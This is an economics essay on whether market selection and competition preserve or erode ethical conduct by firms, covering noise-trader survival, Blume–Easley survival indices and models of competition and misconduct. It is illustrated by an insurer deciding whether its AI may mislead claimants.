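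Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a far more general result. In almost every game with a continuous range of actions, and for almost every kind of distortion in a player's aims, some amount of that distortion raises the player's actual earnings if others can see it. In the two-firm example, a firm that makes 31 units instead of 30 would earn 899 instead of 900 if its rival did not react. But the rival cuts its output to 29.5, and the firm earns 914.50. A small deviation from the best choice barely lowers earnings by itself, while the rival's reaction usually has a noticeable effect. Selection for higher earnings therefore does not produce a population of pure maximizers.

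The theorem does not favour ethical aims in particular, because the helpful amount of a distortion can be negative. A firm that makes 29 units out of concern for its rival's profit earns 884.50, because the rival responds by expanding. It would have earned more if it had been slightly spiteful towards the rival. Heifetz and colleagues also give an example in which distorted aims persist even though players observe them with some error. If nobody can observe the aims at all, maximizing is stable, according to other work they cite.

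### When ethical restraint is a profitable commitment

Some ethical aims work like the commitment to 45 units. A vaccine maker trying to supply as many people as possible may build more capacity than a profit maximizer would, and a rival that sees the factory going up may plan a smaller one. The vaccine maker could then earn more because of its mission. If the two firms competed on price instead, the same mission would push prices down and reduce the vaccine maker's profit.

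The rule against misleading claimants mainly raises costs, and a rival's reaction may reduce the firm's profit further. If an ethical rule raised the first firm's unit cost from 10 to 12 in the example, its profit would fall from 900 to about 822. The higher cost alone accounts for 59 of the lost 78, and the rival's expansion accounts for the rest.

Under price competition, the rival raises its price when the restrained firm does, which helps the restrained firm. But Fershtman and Judd's equations imply that this makes up for less than a third of a small increase in costs. The manager in their model only acts as if costs were higher, so the owner keeps the difference, whereas the restrained insurer has to pay it.

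Customers and business partners may respond more favorably to a restrained firm. A claimant who knows that the insurer's AI cannot mislead her might accept a fair offer without hiring a lawyer. If that saved the insurer more than the $2 million a year that restraint costs, restraint would raise its profit. Claimants would have to know about the rule and believe that the insurer follows it.

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study a visible commitment of this sort. Pairs of strangers play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both do better if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Some people are selfish, while others want to cooperate with anyone likely to do the same. Nobody can tell the two types apart, so if there are too few cooperators, everyone defects. Each person can then choose a moral AI, which cannot defect, or one without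 that limit, and each sees the other's choice before playing. Cooperators who see a moral AI know it is safe to cooperate.

Selfish players also see the moral AI and exploit it. They earn more than the cooperators, so their share of the population grows, and as cooperators become rarer, demand for moral AI eventually falls to zero. Making the AI's choice harder to observe weakens the commitment, so people stop using moral AI while more cooperators remain. If the AI occasionally lets its user defect, but rarely enough that others still trust it, people may keep using it for longer, and selection against cooperators then goes further.

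Ao and Wu's moral AI has no defence, because it must cooperate even with someone who is certain to defect. An honesty rule can be less restrictive. The restrained insurer's AI can investigate a claim that looks inflated and refuse to pay it, as long as it tells the truth about why.

The outcome in the model can also change when people can refuse a partner. Ao and Wu find an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Cooperators then earn as much as selfish players, so selection against cooperators stops. In other equilibria selfish players still do better, so being able to refuse a partner does not always protect cooperators.

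*Interactive Alignment* (2026) models AI agents that can inspect a partner's constitution, the written principles it follows, before accepting a trade. One possible principle is to trade only with agents that follow equally strict restrictions, including this one. This rule would suit a restrained insurer dealing with repair shops or other insurers. It would be less useful with accident victims, who did not choose the insurer handling their claim and cannot easily switch to another.

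*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents may be able to commit themselves in ways humans cannot, but raises the possibility that humans will reprogram the agents' preferences. The restrained insurer's owner can delete the honesty rule in a minute, and outsiders might not find out for months. Fershtman and Judd's managers take each other's contracts seriously partly because owners rarely change them. To get the same benefit, the insurer would have to make its rule harder to drop, for example by writing it into every policy so that a misled claimant could sue for breach.

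## When traders who misjudge the market survive in it

When firms can raise outside money, a less profitable firm lasts as long as its investors keep their wealth. Finance researchers have worked out which investors do, and their results are more exact than any for firms. They started from another argument Friedman published in 1953, about speculators.

Friedman defended flexible exchange rates against critics who feared that speculators would make them unstable. He replied that calling speculation destabilizing is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money" (quoted in the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets*, 2010). To push a price further from its proper level, speculators have to buy when it is already high and sell when it is already low, and anyone who keeps doing that runs out of money.

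Economists often credit Friedman with a broader claim, that markets shift wealth to the traders with the best information until prices reflect their views. Blume and Easley (2006) say in *The Market Organism* that this is a mistake, and that Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the idea to asset markets in the 1960s. Even Friedman's narrower claim has exceptions. In the economy Ljungqvist describes in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, shocks to money supply growth persist, and speculators make exchange rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. Friedman's claim holds if the shocks are short-lived, because speculators then buy currencies that are only temporarily weak.

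### How mistaken traders can earn more

The best-known challenge to Friedman concerns noise traders, who act on mistaken beliefs about returns. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) built a model in which noise traders can earn more on average than investors who judge the market correctly.

In the model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend. One is safe, because its owner can always exchange it for goods at a fixed price. The other is in limited supply, so its price depends on what the next buyers will pay. Investors buy when they are young and sell to the next generation when they are old. Noise traders' estimates of their future selling price are wrong by a random amount, while the other investors know how likely each price is.

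The second asset's dividend is certain, so it is risky only because the next generation of noise traders may be more pessimistic than this one. An accurate investor who buys the asset at a low price may have to sell it at an even lower one. Accurate investors therefore bet only modestly against the noise traders, and they hold the asset only if its price is low enough to compensate them for the risk. If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the asset than accurate investors do, so they collect more of that compensation.

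De Long and colleagues calculate the noise traders' average return minus that of the accurate investors as

m − (1 + r)²(m² + s²) ÷ (2γns²)

where m is the average amount by which noise traders overestimate the price, s² is the variance of their misjudgements, n is their share of all investors, r is the dividend and γ measures aversion to risk. The first m is the gain from holding more of the risky asset. The m² reflects the fact that optimism raises the price and so reduces the reward. The s² above the line is the effect Friedman had in mind: noise traders buy most when other noise traders are buying too, and so they tend to buy high and sell low. Everything below the line reflects the risk that keeps accurate investors from exploiting these mistakes.

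Noise traders who are pessimistic on average, or wildly optimistic, earn less than accurate investors. Moderate optimists can earn more, but they are still worse off by their own standards because the extra return does not make up for the extra risk.

Noise traders' higher returns matter if other people copy their strategy. In one version of the model, a few newcomers in each generation adopt whichever strategy has recently earned more. Noise traders then take over the market if their share starts above a certain threshold and dwindle if it starts below. If the dividend is also uncertain and newcomers switch slowly, noise traders keep a positive share on average. But if newcomers also consider how risky each strategy was, the noise traders' influence fades. An insurer behaves like the newcomers who look only at returns if it copies a rival's deceptive instructions after one profitable year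 without considering the lawsuits they might bring.

### A high average and a poor trader

De Long and colleagues warned that a higher average return does not prove that noise traders survive, because these traders might be almost certain to end up poor, with a small chance of great wealth raising their average.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails each cost 50 cents, and traders bet all their wealth on every toss.

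| Share bet on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average growth per toss | Long-run growth per toss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50% | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | 4% | about 2% |
| 90% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 16% | about −25% |
| 100% | × 2.0 | × 0 | 20% | ruin at the first tails |

The trader who bets 90% on heads has much higher average wealth than the one who bets 60%. But a few extremely lucky sequences raise that average, and almost every trader who bets 90% on heads ends up with next to nothing.

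De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) argue in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* that noise traders can come to dominate the market. In their model, noise traders misjudge how much returns vary, and their trades do not affect prices. They take excessive risks and consume more than rational investors do, yet the probability that they eventually hold a high share of all wealth is close to one.

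In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) argue that if noise traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders could profit by betting against them. They object that the model rules this out by fixing prices in advance.

They also reject the argument that bad luck can ruin individual noise traders without ruining the group. To test it, they give each trader a separate coin. With the odds in the table, a trader who bets 90% on heads needs at least 74 heads in 100 tosses to break even, and only about one in 400 gets that many. A few lucky traders can keep up the total wealth of a large group for a while, but for any fixed number of traders, however large, the group's share of wealth eventually falls to almost nothing. The opposite result requires assuming infinitely many traders first and then letting time pass.

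In a 1992 article, Blume and Easley asked which betting rule wins when everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth. They found that the market selects the rule with the fastest expected growth of wealth, compounded from one bet to the next. If only one trader uses such a rule, that trader eventually owns everything. The best rule, which gamblers call the Kelly rule, is to bet on each outcome in proportion to its true probability, so here a trader would bet 60% on heads.

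Not all rational investors want to follow this rule. Someone who cares only about average wealth should bet everything on heads, while a very cautious person may prefer to bet half on each side and never lose money. Both can know the true odds and act sensibly given their preferences, yet still fall behind someone who bets 60% on heads out of habit. As with Dutta and Radner's firms, the policy that does best on average need not be the one that survives.

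The rule also suggests how a mistake could help. A cautious investor who would bet 52% on heads if they knew the true odds might bet closer to 60% if they were somewhat overconfident.

### Patience and accuracy

Alvaro Sandroni reached a simpler result in 2000 by letting traders choose how much to save, so that a cautious investor can make up for slow growth by consuming less. He assumed complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event, and found that if some of a group of equally patient traders have correct expectations, only they survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies. In complete markets with limited total resources, survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

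If each event is independent of earlier ones, like the toss of a coin, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor, and I is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the trader's beliefs. To calculate I, take each possible outcome, multiply its true probability p by the natural logarithm of p divided by the probability q that the trader assigns to it, and add up the results:

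I = Σ p ln(p ÷ q)

Relative entropy is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

Suppose the coin is fair and a trader believes that it lands heads 60% of the time. Then

I = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.0204

In Blume and Easley's example, traders have logarithmic utility, so each saves a fixed fraction of wealth and divides bets between heads and tails according to how likely they believe each is. The ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to that of an equally patient trader who knows the coin is fair rises by 20% after heads and falls by 20% after tails. One head and one tail together leave the ratio at 96% of its starting value, and after 34 tosses, half of them heads, it has fallen to about half.

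Luck can hide this decline for a while. After 34 tosses, the mistaken trader still has a 30% chance of being ahead of an accurate trader who started with the same wealth. After 340 tosses, the chance is about 3%.

Attitudes to risk don't affect which traders survive, because each trader gives up consumption in futures they think unlikely in exchange for more in futures they think likely. A trader who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time is practically certain that about 60% of a long series of tosses will be heads, and so sells nearly everything that would pay off otherwise. The trader who knows the coin is fair buys those claims, which pay off because about half the tosses are heads.

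A trader who misjudges the odds can outlast an accurate one by being more patient. With a discount factor of 0.97, the mistaken trader has an index of −0.0305 − 0.0204 = −0.0509. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 has a slightly lower index, −0.0513. The mistaken trader therefore wins, but slowly, since the accurate trader's relative wealth takes about 1,600 tosses to halve. In the end, a ticket for heads costs 60 cents on the dollar even though the coin is fair.

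Selection can also make prices worse when no trader has the right belief. In this market, the price of a ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose one trader believes the chance of heads is 60% and owns a third of the wealth, while an equally patient trader believes it is 45% and owns the rest. The price of heads starts at the correct price of 50 cents because their errors cancel out. But the second trader's error is smaller, so that trader eventually owns nearly everything and the price settles at 45 cents.

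If two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and one thinks the chance of heads is 60% while the other thinks it is 40%, their errors are equally large and neither is driven out of the market. Their shares of wealth swing back and forth forever, and the price of a bet that pays $1 on heads moves between roughly 40 and 60 cents.

Traders who learn the true odds may still not survive in the market. Blume and Easley compare equally patient traders who update their beliefs correctly but have different numbers of unknown quantities to estimate. All of them eventually learn the true odds, but those with more to estimate learn more slowly and lose their share of the market.

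### Where selection on beliefs fails

No real market offers a claim on every future event. Without a full set of such claims, a trader who misjudges returns can come to own most of the wealth. In an example from Blume and Easley (2008), two traders start with equal wealth and buy the same asset. One knows that each dollar invested will return $2, and the other wrongly expects $3. The optimist saves more because of the higher expected return, but both earn the same actual return on what they save. By the tenth period, the accurate trader owns only 2.5% of their combined wealth.

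The accurate trader would like to bet against the optimist, but the only asset for sale is the one they both hold. If someone offered a ticket that paid only when the return was $3, the optimist would overpay for it and lose money to the accurate trader. But mistaken traders do not always survive in incomplete markets. Sandroni pointed out that these markets still favour a trader with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, because that trader's saving does not depend on expected returns.

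The same thing could happen with insurers. An owner who is too optimistic about the profits from honesty may reinvest more than a rival with accurate expectations. Other people can refuse to invest in the insurer, but they have no easy way to profit from the mistake at the owner's expense, especially if nobody trades the insurer's shares.

Removing the mistaken traders is also not obviously desirable. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, describe two people betting on which of two events will happen, each giving a different event a 60% chance. After betting, each consumes 0.6 if the event they expected happens and 0.4 otherwise. If the true odds are close to even, both would be better off, judged by those odds, consuming 0.5 either way. Restricting trade can therefore benefit people who would have chosen to bet.

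Economic growth changes the index as well. When Blume and Easley let total resources grow at a steady rate g, and give traders constant relative risk aversion, the comparison between them comes down to

ln β − I − ag

where a is the trader's coefficient of relative risk aversion. It matters here because it also measures how much the trader dislikes uneven consumption over time. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later, and those with a high a want to consume some of that future income now. They save less as a result. With growth of 2% per toss and equal patience, the trader who wrongly believes in 60% heads and has an a of 1 outlasts an accurate trader with an a of 2.1.

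Traders who misjudge the market can also survive under other kinds of preferences. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, studies people who judge their consumption against a standard of living set by the whole economy, and finds that how strongly they do so helps determine who survives. In some cases, a trader who wrongly dismisses a useful public signal survives, while one who trusts it far too much does not. Borovička (2020) considers recursive preferences, which separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. With these preferences, accurate and mistaken traders can both survive indefinitely, or either can come to dominate by chance.

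Whether mistaken traders survive is also a separate question from whether they affect prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that traders can influence prices even when their share of wealth has become negligible. They may bet heavily on outcomes that everyone else considers nearly impossible, which helps set the price of claims that pay out if those outcomes occur. If such an outcome would matter enough to investors, the price of these claims affects the value of the whole market. A firm with a tiny market share may not have comparable influence, because it usually can't concentrate its business on a few rare events.

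*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, October 2026) explains the survival of mistaken traders by their effect on others. Its model divides traders into disciplined ones, who follow careful rules, and heuristic ones, who rely on emotion or follow trends. Disciplined traders do best when they are rare, because they profit from the others' mistakes. Heuristic traders also do best when they are rare, because disciplined traders keep prices reasonable and are always ready to trade. Each group grows when it outperforms the other and shrinks when it does worse.

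If the two groups have the same baseline performance, the long-run share of disciplined traders is

(b − K) ÷ (b + d)

where b is the benefit disciplined traders get from heuristic ones, d is the benefit in the other direction, and K is the extra cost of disciplined trading. As long as b + d is positive, both groups survive if K is less than b and greater than −d. In Zhang's example, b is 1, d is 0.6 and K is 0.4, so 37.5% of traders end up disciplined. Suppose AI now removes the extra cost. The disciplined share rises to 62.5%, but heuristic traders disappear only if disciplined trading becomes cheaper than heuristic trading by at least 0.6.

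If the groups harm each other and b + d is negative, the market may instead have a tipping point, with one group taking over if it starts above the threshold and the other if it does not. Zhang suggests that AI could cause such a change if many traders used similar models and crowded into the same trades.

These results depend on Zhang's assumption that a group does better when it is rare, but Zhang does not model the prices that would have to produce this benefit. The assumption fails in Blume and Easley's coin market. The mistaken trader there falls behind at the same average rate however rare such traders become, because the relative gain or loss on each toss does not depend on the price of tickets. The economist Norman shows that consumption shares under logarithmic utility follow the same kind of growth equation as Zhang's groups, but this does not establish who benefits from whom.

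Still, Zhang's conditions can help explain how honest and deceptive insurers might survive together. Customers have more reason to look for an honest insurer if most mislead claimants, but if most are honest, customers stop checking and a deceptive insurer can profit from their trust. However, if dishonesty became so common that customers stopped believing any insurer's promises, being rare would not help an honest insurer.

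### Paying for ethics from consumption or from capital

What traders like to consume does not affect their survival, which was also true of the firm owners in Blume and Easley's earlier model. An owner can therefore pay for ethical conduct out of personal consumption without losing market share, but will lose share by paying for it out of capital.

Suppose again that competition has removed economic profit, so that the unrestrained insurer earns 8% on its $100 million of capital and the restrained one earns 6%. Both owners have logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, so they normally reinvest 95% of what they have at the end of the year. The table also includes an owner who runs an unrestrained insurer but pays $2 million of his own money to claimants whom its AI misled.

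| Owner, in $ million | Wealth at year-end | Reinvested | Paid to claimants by the owner | Owner's other spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrestrained | 108 | 102.6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Unrestrained, repays misled claimants | 108 | 102.6 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Restrained, reinvests 95% | 106 | 100.7 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Restrained, cuts own spending | 106 | 102.6 | 0 | 3.4 |

The owner who repays claimants counts the $2 million as part of his yearly spending, so he saves as much as before and keeps up with the rival. An honesty rule, by contrast, usually lowers the return on every dollar in the business. On the survival index, the lower return is a disadvantage of 0.0187 a year, nearly as large as the disadvantage from believing that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time.

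The restrained owner can avoid falling behind by living on $3.4 million instead of $5.3 million. He would then reinvest 96.8% of his wealth, as someone with a discount factor of 0.968 would do anyway. Shareholders could have the same effect by accepting lower dividends. But even an owner who spent nothing could offset a cost of at most $5.4 million a year, and any further cost would have to come out of capital.

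One of several differences between traders and firms is that the theorems describe who keeps their wealth, not which business practices survive. An owner who wants to do good could sell the honest insurer, buy shares in its deceptive rival and give the dividends to charity. He would keep his wealth, but the insurer's honesty rule would not survive.

A mistaken trader also loses money directly to the people on the other side of the bet. The restrained insurer's rival makes no such gain, because the $2 million that the honesty rule costs goes to claimants. But the insurer lacks the protection that noise traders have in the model by De Long and colleagues, because its honesty does not make competing with it riskier.

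Traders in these models keep the same beliefs and patience forever. An insurer's owner eventually retires, dies or sells, and the next owner may be less patient. A slight advantage in patience that takes more than a thousand rounds to have an effect does little for a firm that changes owners every few decades.

The pace is different too. Blume and Easley (2008) expect shifts in wealth to drive well-developed financial markets, because people there may trade much faster than they learn from each other. In a slow market, such as housing in a small town, they expect learning to come first. Insurance seems closer to housing, since a customer may renew a policy only once a year, while an insurer can change its AI's instructions in an afternoon. If each round were an annual renewal, the 34 rounds that halve a mistaken trader's relative wealth would take 34 years, leaving owners plenty of time to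 copy their rivals or give up the rule.

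## Whether competition erodes ethical conduct or leaves it alone

An insurer that slowly falls behind a less scrupulous rival may drop ethical rules from its AI's instructions long before it fails. Economists disagree about whether tougher competition makes owners do this.

### When owners can no longer afford their ethics

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. He assumes that a firm's owner values ethical behaviour but pays for less of it when his income falls, as he would with holidays or restaurant meals.

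One of his examples is child labour. Suppose a factory sells 10,000 pairs of shoes a year at $12, and each pair costs $10 to make with adult workers or $9 with children. An owner who hires only adults earns $20,000 and gives up another $10,000, a third of what he could earn. If some rivals then hire children and cut the price to $11, he earns $10,000 and gives up half of what he could earn. At a price of $10 he gives up all of it. Many owners would give in as the price fell, even though the saving from hiring children stayed at $1 a pair. Competition eliminates only the owners who still refuse when the price reaches $9, because they lose $10,000 a year and eventually have to close.

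This argument covers only misconduct that saves money. Shleifer gives the example of a bribe that lowers a firm's customs duty. Because this cuts the firm's costs, competitors come under pressure to pay bribes too, and neither the firm nor the official has a reason to report it. He contrasts this with a bribe for a permit that the firm was entitled to anyway, which raises the firm's costs and gives it every reason to complain. An insurer that misleads claimants saves money, so the practice can spread as the customs bribe can, though a claimant who finds out may well complain.

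Shleifer doubts that customers will solve the problem, because "in the short run people want cheaper shoes". Moral pressure can work on a company like Nike, whose brand earns it more than a normal profit, but it rarely works on firms without such a surplus. But he expects competition to improve ethical conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethics through both private choices and law enforcement. He also expects the moral views of richer societies to become less tribal.

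The long-run claim concerns whole countries and offers little comfort to the factory owner, because cheaper shoes make many buyers slightly richer while he alone bears the lost income. Growth would help insurance claimants mainly if a richer public demanded stricter laws on claims handling, since those would bind every insurer. The long-run claim also assumes that people become more ethical as they get richer, which is debatable, as Thanassoulis (2023) points out in *Competition and Misconduct*.

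### Caring people who trade as if they were selfish

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, prove that people who care about each other may behave in a competitive market exactly as if they did not. Suppose a shopper wants everyone else to eat well. If the market is so large that she cannot affect prices, her purchases don't change other people's incomes or the prices they face. They affect only what she eats, so she buys what a selfish person with her tastes would buy.

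The result requires that her ranking of the things she could buy does not depend on what others have. Someone who wants a bigger car because the neighbours have one does not meet this condition. She must also always want more for herself, which excludes anyone so uneasy about being rich that they would rather consume less.

Joel Sobel reached a similar conclusion in 2015 for large auctions in which buyers and sellers are anonymous. But Dewatripont and Tirole point out in *The Morality of Markets* (2023) that people in both models can affect others only through the quantities they trade and the resulting prices. An insurer's misleading letter, by contrast, harms the claimant who receives it, and the insurer's owner can object to that harm regardless of what happens to prices.

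Dufwenberg and colleagues also assume that firms maximize profit, so only the consumers in their model care about others. They admit that this assumption is hard to justify once owners care about others too. For example, small shareholders who envy a large one might vote to keep the firm's profits down. Their theorem is more useful as a warning against inferring motives from behaviour, because many people whose purchases look selfish may care about others.

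### Why tougher competition may change nothing

Dewatripont and Tirole model suppliers who care about both profit and ethics. Each one chooses a price and a level of ethics to make the following as large as possible:

V = (p − c) × D + α × W

Here p is the price, c the cost of serving a customer, D the number of customers, W the social value of what the whole industry does, and α the weight the supplier gives to that value. More ethical conduct may raise the cost or reduce the number of customers, as when a doctor refuses to write false sick notes.

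Suppose the restrained insurer sells a million policies at $100 each, so its honesty rule costs $2 per policy. Its owner would give up as much as $3 per policy to keep the AI from misleading claimants. If deception would bring an economic profit of $5 per policy, honesty leaves him with $3 in money and $3 in moral satisfaction, a total of $6. If competition cuts the profit from deception to $2.50, honesty leaves him with $0.50 in money and the same $3 in satisfaction, a total of $3.50. He is $1 better off with the rule in both cases. An owner who valued honesty at only $1 per policy would deceive claimants in both cases.

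In general, the supplier raises its level of ethics up to the point where

α × W′ = c′ + φ′

where W′ is the social value, per customer, of slightly more ethical conduct, c′ is what it adds to the cost, and φ′ is the price cut needed to keep customers equally satisfied. Neither the number of customers nor their readiness to switch appears in the condition, so the strength of competition does not affect the choice.

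An ethical firm loses more customers when competition is tough, but it also loses less profit on each one. Suppose an insurer adds 10 cents to its premium to pay for a fairer practice and loses 2% of its customers, in a market where the most profitable markup is $5. The lost business costs it 10 cents per original customer. If tougher competition doubles the loss of customers to 4%, it also halves the most profitable markup to $2.50, so the lost business still costs 10 cents per original customer.

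This undermines replacement logic, which depends on an honest insurer losing its customers to a deceptive one. The honest insurer can keep those customers by leaving its premium unchanged and accepting a thinner margin, so no other insurer can deceive them. The result holds whether owners care about all the harm in their industry or only the harm their own firm does.

The argument that competition leaves ethical conduct alone assumes that owners care in proportion to the number of people affected. An owner who considers deception wrong in itself may not object twice as strongly when his firm doubles in size. An insurer's honesty rule that costs $2 million a year with a million policies costs $20 million with ten million, while the owner's objection stays the same. He is therefore more likely to drop the rule if competition leaves him with more customers, and less likely to if it divides the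 same customers among more firms. If he follows Kant and acts as he would want every insurer to act, he keeps the rule however strong competition is.

The model also leaves out Shleifer's mechanism, because α stays the same when the owner gets poorer. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on who owns the firm. The founder of a small shoe factory lives on its profits and gets poorer whenever the price of shoes falls. Someone who holds shares in hundreds of companies will barely notice a bad year at one insurer, so a large listed company seems closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's assumption.

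### Firms that cannot lower their prices

Competition does affect ethics if firms cannot adjust their prices. Suppose a town has two doctors, a regulator has fixed their fee so that each patient brings $20 of profit, and every patient prefers a doctor who writes false sick notes. If both doctors write them and one stops, all her patients will switch to the other and get their false notes there, so her refusal will not prevent any.

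But if both doctors refuse, the first to give in takes the other's half of the patients, and the whole town then gets false notes. She gains $10 for each patient in town, so she keeps refusing if preventing a false note is worth at least $10 to her. The same two doctors could therefore both end up honest or both end up dishonest, depending on what each expects of the other. Dewatripont and Tirole find that, when prices are fixed, more competition worsens conduct if customers like the misconduct and improves it if they prefer ethical suppliers.

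A firm with no margin left also cannot cut its price. If deception brings in only $1 per policy, a completely honest insurer loses $1 on each, however much its owner values honesty. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that such a firm must break even. Its owner must then choose between treating each claimant better and having more customers, because he cannot help people who are insured elsewhere. He might tell claimants about some of the benefits they have overlooked and keep quiet about the rest.

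As competition intensifies, an ethical owner loses nearly all his customers if he charges even a slightly higher premium, so his standards fall towards those of the least ethical firm. Non-profits face the same pressure because they have no profit to give up. In the model, a market of non-profits serves society as well as possible until one for-profit firm enters, and if competition is intense, they all then sink to roughly its level. Dewatripont and Tirole prove this for markets where misconduct attracts customers, but the reasoning also seems to apply where misconduct only saves money. An owner who refused to adapt at all would lose his customers and face elimination.

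Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock, which found that non-profit hospitals tied managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results when they faced more competition from for-profit hospitals. This is some evidence that competition erodes ethical conduct, though it does not prove that the hospitals treated patients worse.

The restrained insurer can belong to either group. Its rule costs 2% of revenue, so it can freely choose whether to keep the rule as long as an unrestrained rival's economic profit exceeds 2% of revenue. Below that, it can keep the whole rule only if its investors accept a lower return. In 2025, American property and casualty insurers had plenty of room for such a rule, and health insurers had almost none. Margins change so much from year to year that a company can move between the groups quickly. An owner who removes the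 rule in a bad year may not restore it when margins recover.

Very ethical owners can also choose to give up their profit margins. They have an extra reason to cut prices, because each customer they win from a deceptive rival is one fewer person for that rival to mislead. Dewatripont and Tirole find that ethical firms may even end up with larger market shares than unethical ones if misconduct attracts customers, enough of their rivals are unethical, and the ethical firms can still cover their costs.

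### Which markets encourage misconduct

Thanassoulis adds punishment to the problem. In his model, firms announce their prices, customers choose a firm, and each firm then secretly decides how much to gain by cheating them. The more it takes, the more likely a regulator is to prove misconduct and confiscate part of its profit. If the owner weighs the harm to each customer, the firm takes this many dollars per customer:

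(1 − e − f × margin) ÷ 2f

where e is the owner's moral discomfort, in dollars, for each dollar taken, and f is the share of profit that the firm can expect to lose for each dollar taken. The margin is the honest profit per customer, and the firm takes nothing if the result is negative. Suppose e is 0.3 and f is 0.1. A firm with a margin of $7 does not cheat, one with a margin of $5 takes $1 from each customer, and one with a margin of $3 takes $2.

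As in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, losing customers does not by itself change the firm's conduct, because the gain from cheating and the guilt over it shrink together. A thinner profit margin does change its conduct, because the regulator then has less to confiscate.

The effect of competition therefore depends on whether new entrants shrink or widen margins. In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, firms respond to entry by cutting prices, so margins shrink and misconduct grows. In a niche market, firms give up on customers who might leave and charge loyal ones more, so margins widen and misconduct falls. He cites credit cards, whose interest rates have stayed well above the banks' cost of funds even though hundreds of banks compete.

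Some kinds of misconduct also provoke instinctive disgust, which Thanassoulis models as equally strong however many customers the firm cheats. In this model, small firms are therefore less likely to cheat in these ways. Taking $2 from each of a million customers brings in $2 million, which might overcome an owner's disgust, but a firm with a thousand customers would gain only $2,000.

| Owner's reaction to the misconduct | Kind of market | Few firms | Many small firms |
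|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the harm | Mass | Honest | Misconduct |
| Weighs the harm | Niche | Misconduct | Honest |
| Instinctive disgust | Mass | Honest | Honest |
| Instinctive disgust | Niche | Misconduct | Honest |

When owners feel disgust at misconduct, a market with a moderate number of firms can end up either honest or dishonest. Wary customers can also keep firms honest, because they suspect that a cheap firm will cheat them. When owners weigh the harm they cause, misconduct disappears if, for example, half of all customers are wary and each dollar a firm takes costs its victim at least $4.

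Firms missold payment protection insurance to British borrowers, who bought it to cover their repayments if they could not pay. This happened despite heavy competition, with 6,619 firms active in the market in 2008, and the scandal cost the industry tens of billions of pounds. Thanassoulis conjectures that misselling provokes little instinctive disgust in the people who do it. If misleading claimants also provokes little disgust, and customers choose insurers mainly by price, the restrained insurer is in the one kind of market where having many small firms encourages misconduct.

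AI could make this worse. Thanassoulis cites research suggesting that people react most emotionally to harm they cause directly. A manager who deletes a line from an AI's instructions never speaks to the accident victim, and may feel less distress than an employee who lies to the victim on the phone.

Professional training could have the opposite effect if it taught people to treat misconduct as breaking a rule instead of weighing the harm it does. Thanassoulis thinks such training would help most in crowded mass markets such as financial advice. It could backfire in a mass market with only a few large firms, where the profit from misconduct may be big enough to overcome people's disgust at breaking the rule. Once people in the model have broken it, they have no moral reason to limit how much they take.

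His model also provides an argument against replacement logic. Suppose one of two competing owners becomes more ethical. She cheats her customers less and raises her price to make up for some of the lost income. In a mass market, her rival raises his price too, and since he now has a larger margin to lose, he also cheats less. Thanassoulis cites a 2006 study by Kwok and Tadesse, who found that corruption among local firms fell after more ethical multinationals entered their market. But the multinationals may have chosen countries where corruption was already falling.

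### Evidence from emissions tests and experiments

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Drivers want their cars to pass, but passing a car that pollutes too much is illegal and harms everyone who breathes the air. Facilities with more competitors passed a larger share of the vehicles they tested and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

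A correlation between competition and pass rates could have other causes. Testing stations with many competitors might be in richer areas, where people drive newer cars. But that would not easily explain why these stations also lose more of the customers they fail. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition has this effect especially where firms cannot compete freely on price, which fits the example of the two doctors. The evidence is less directly relevant to insurers. Unlike a false pass, a misleading letter does not benefit the customer, so deception can attract customers only if the insurer uses the money it saves to lower premiums.

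Carmakers set their own prices, which makes them a harder case for Dewatripont and Tirole. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that measured competition by each manufacturer's market share and by the number of similar models buyers could choose instead. The study found that stronger competition led to more cheating on emissions. Thanassoulis's model could explain this if competition had left the carmakers with thin margins, and so with less to lose from being caught.

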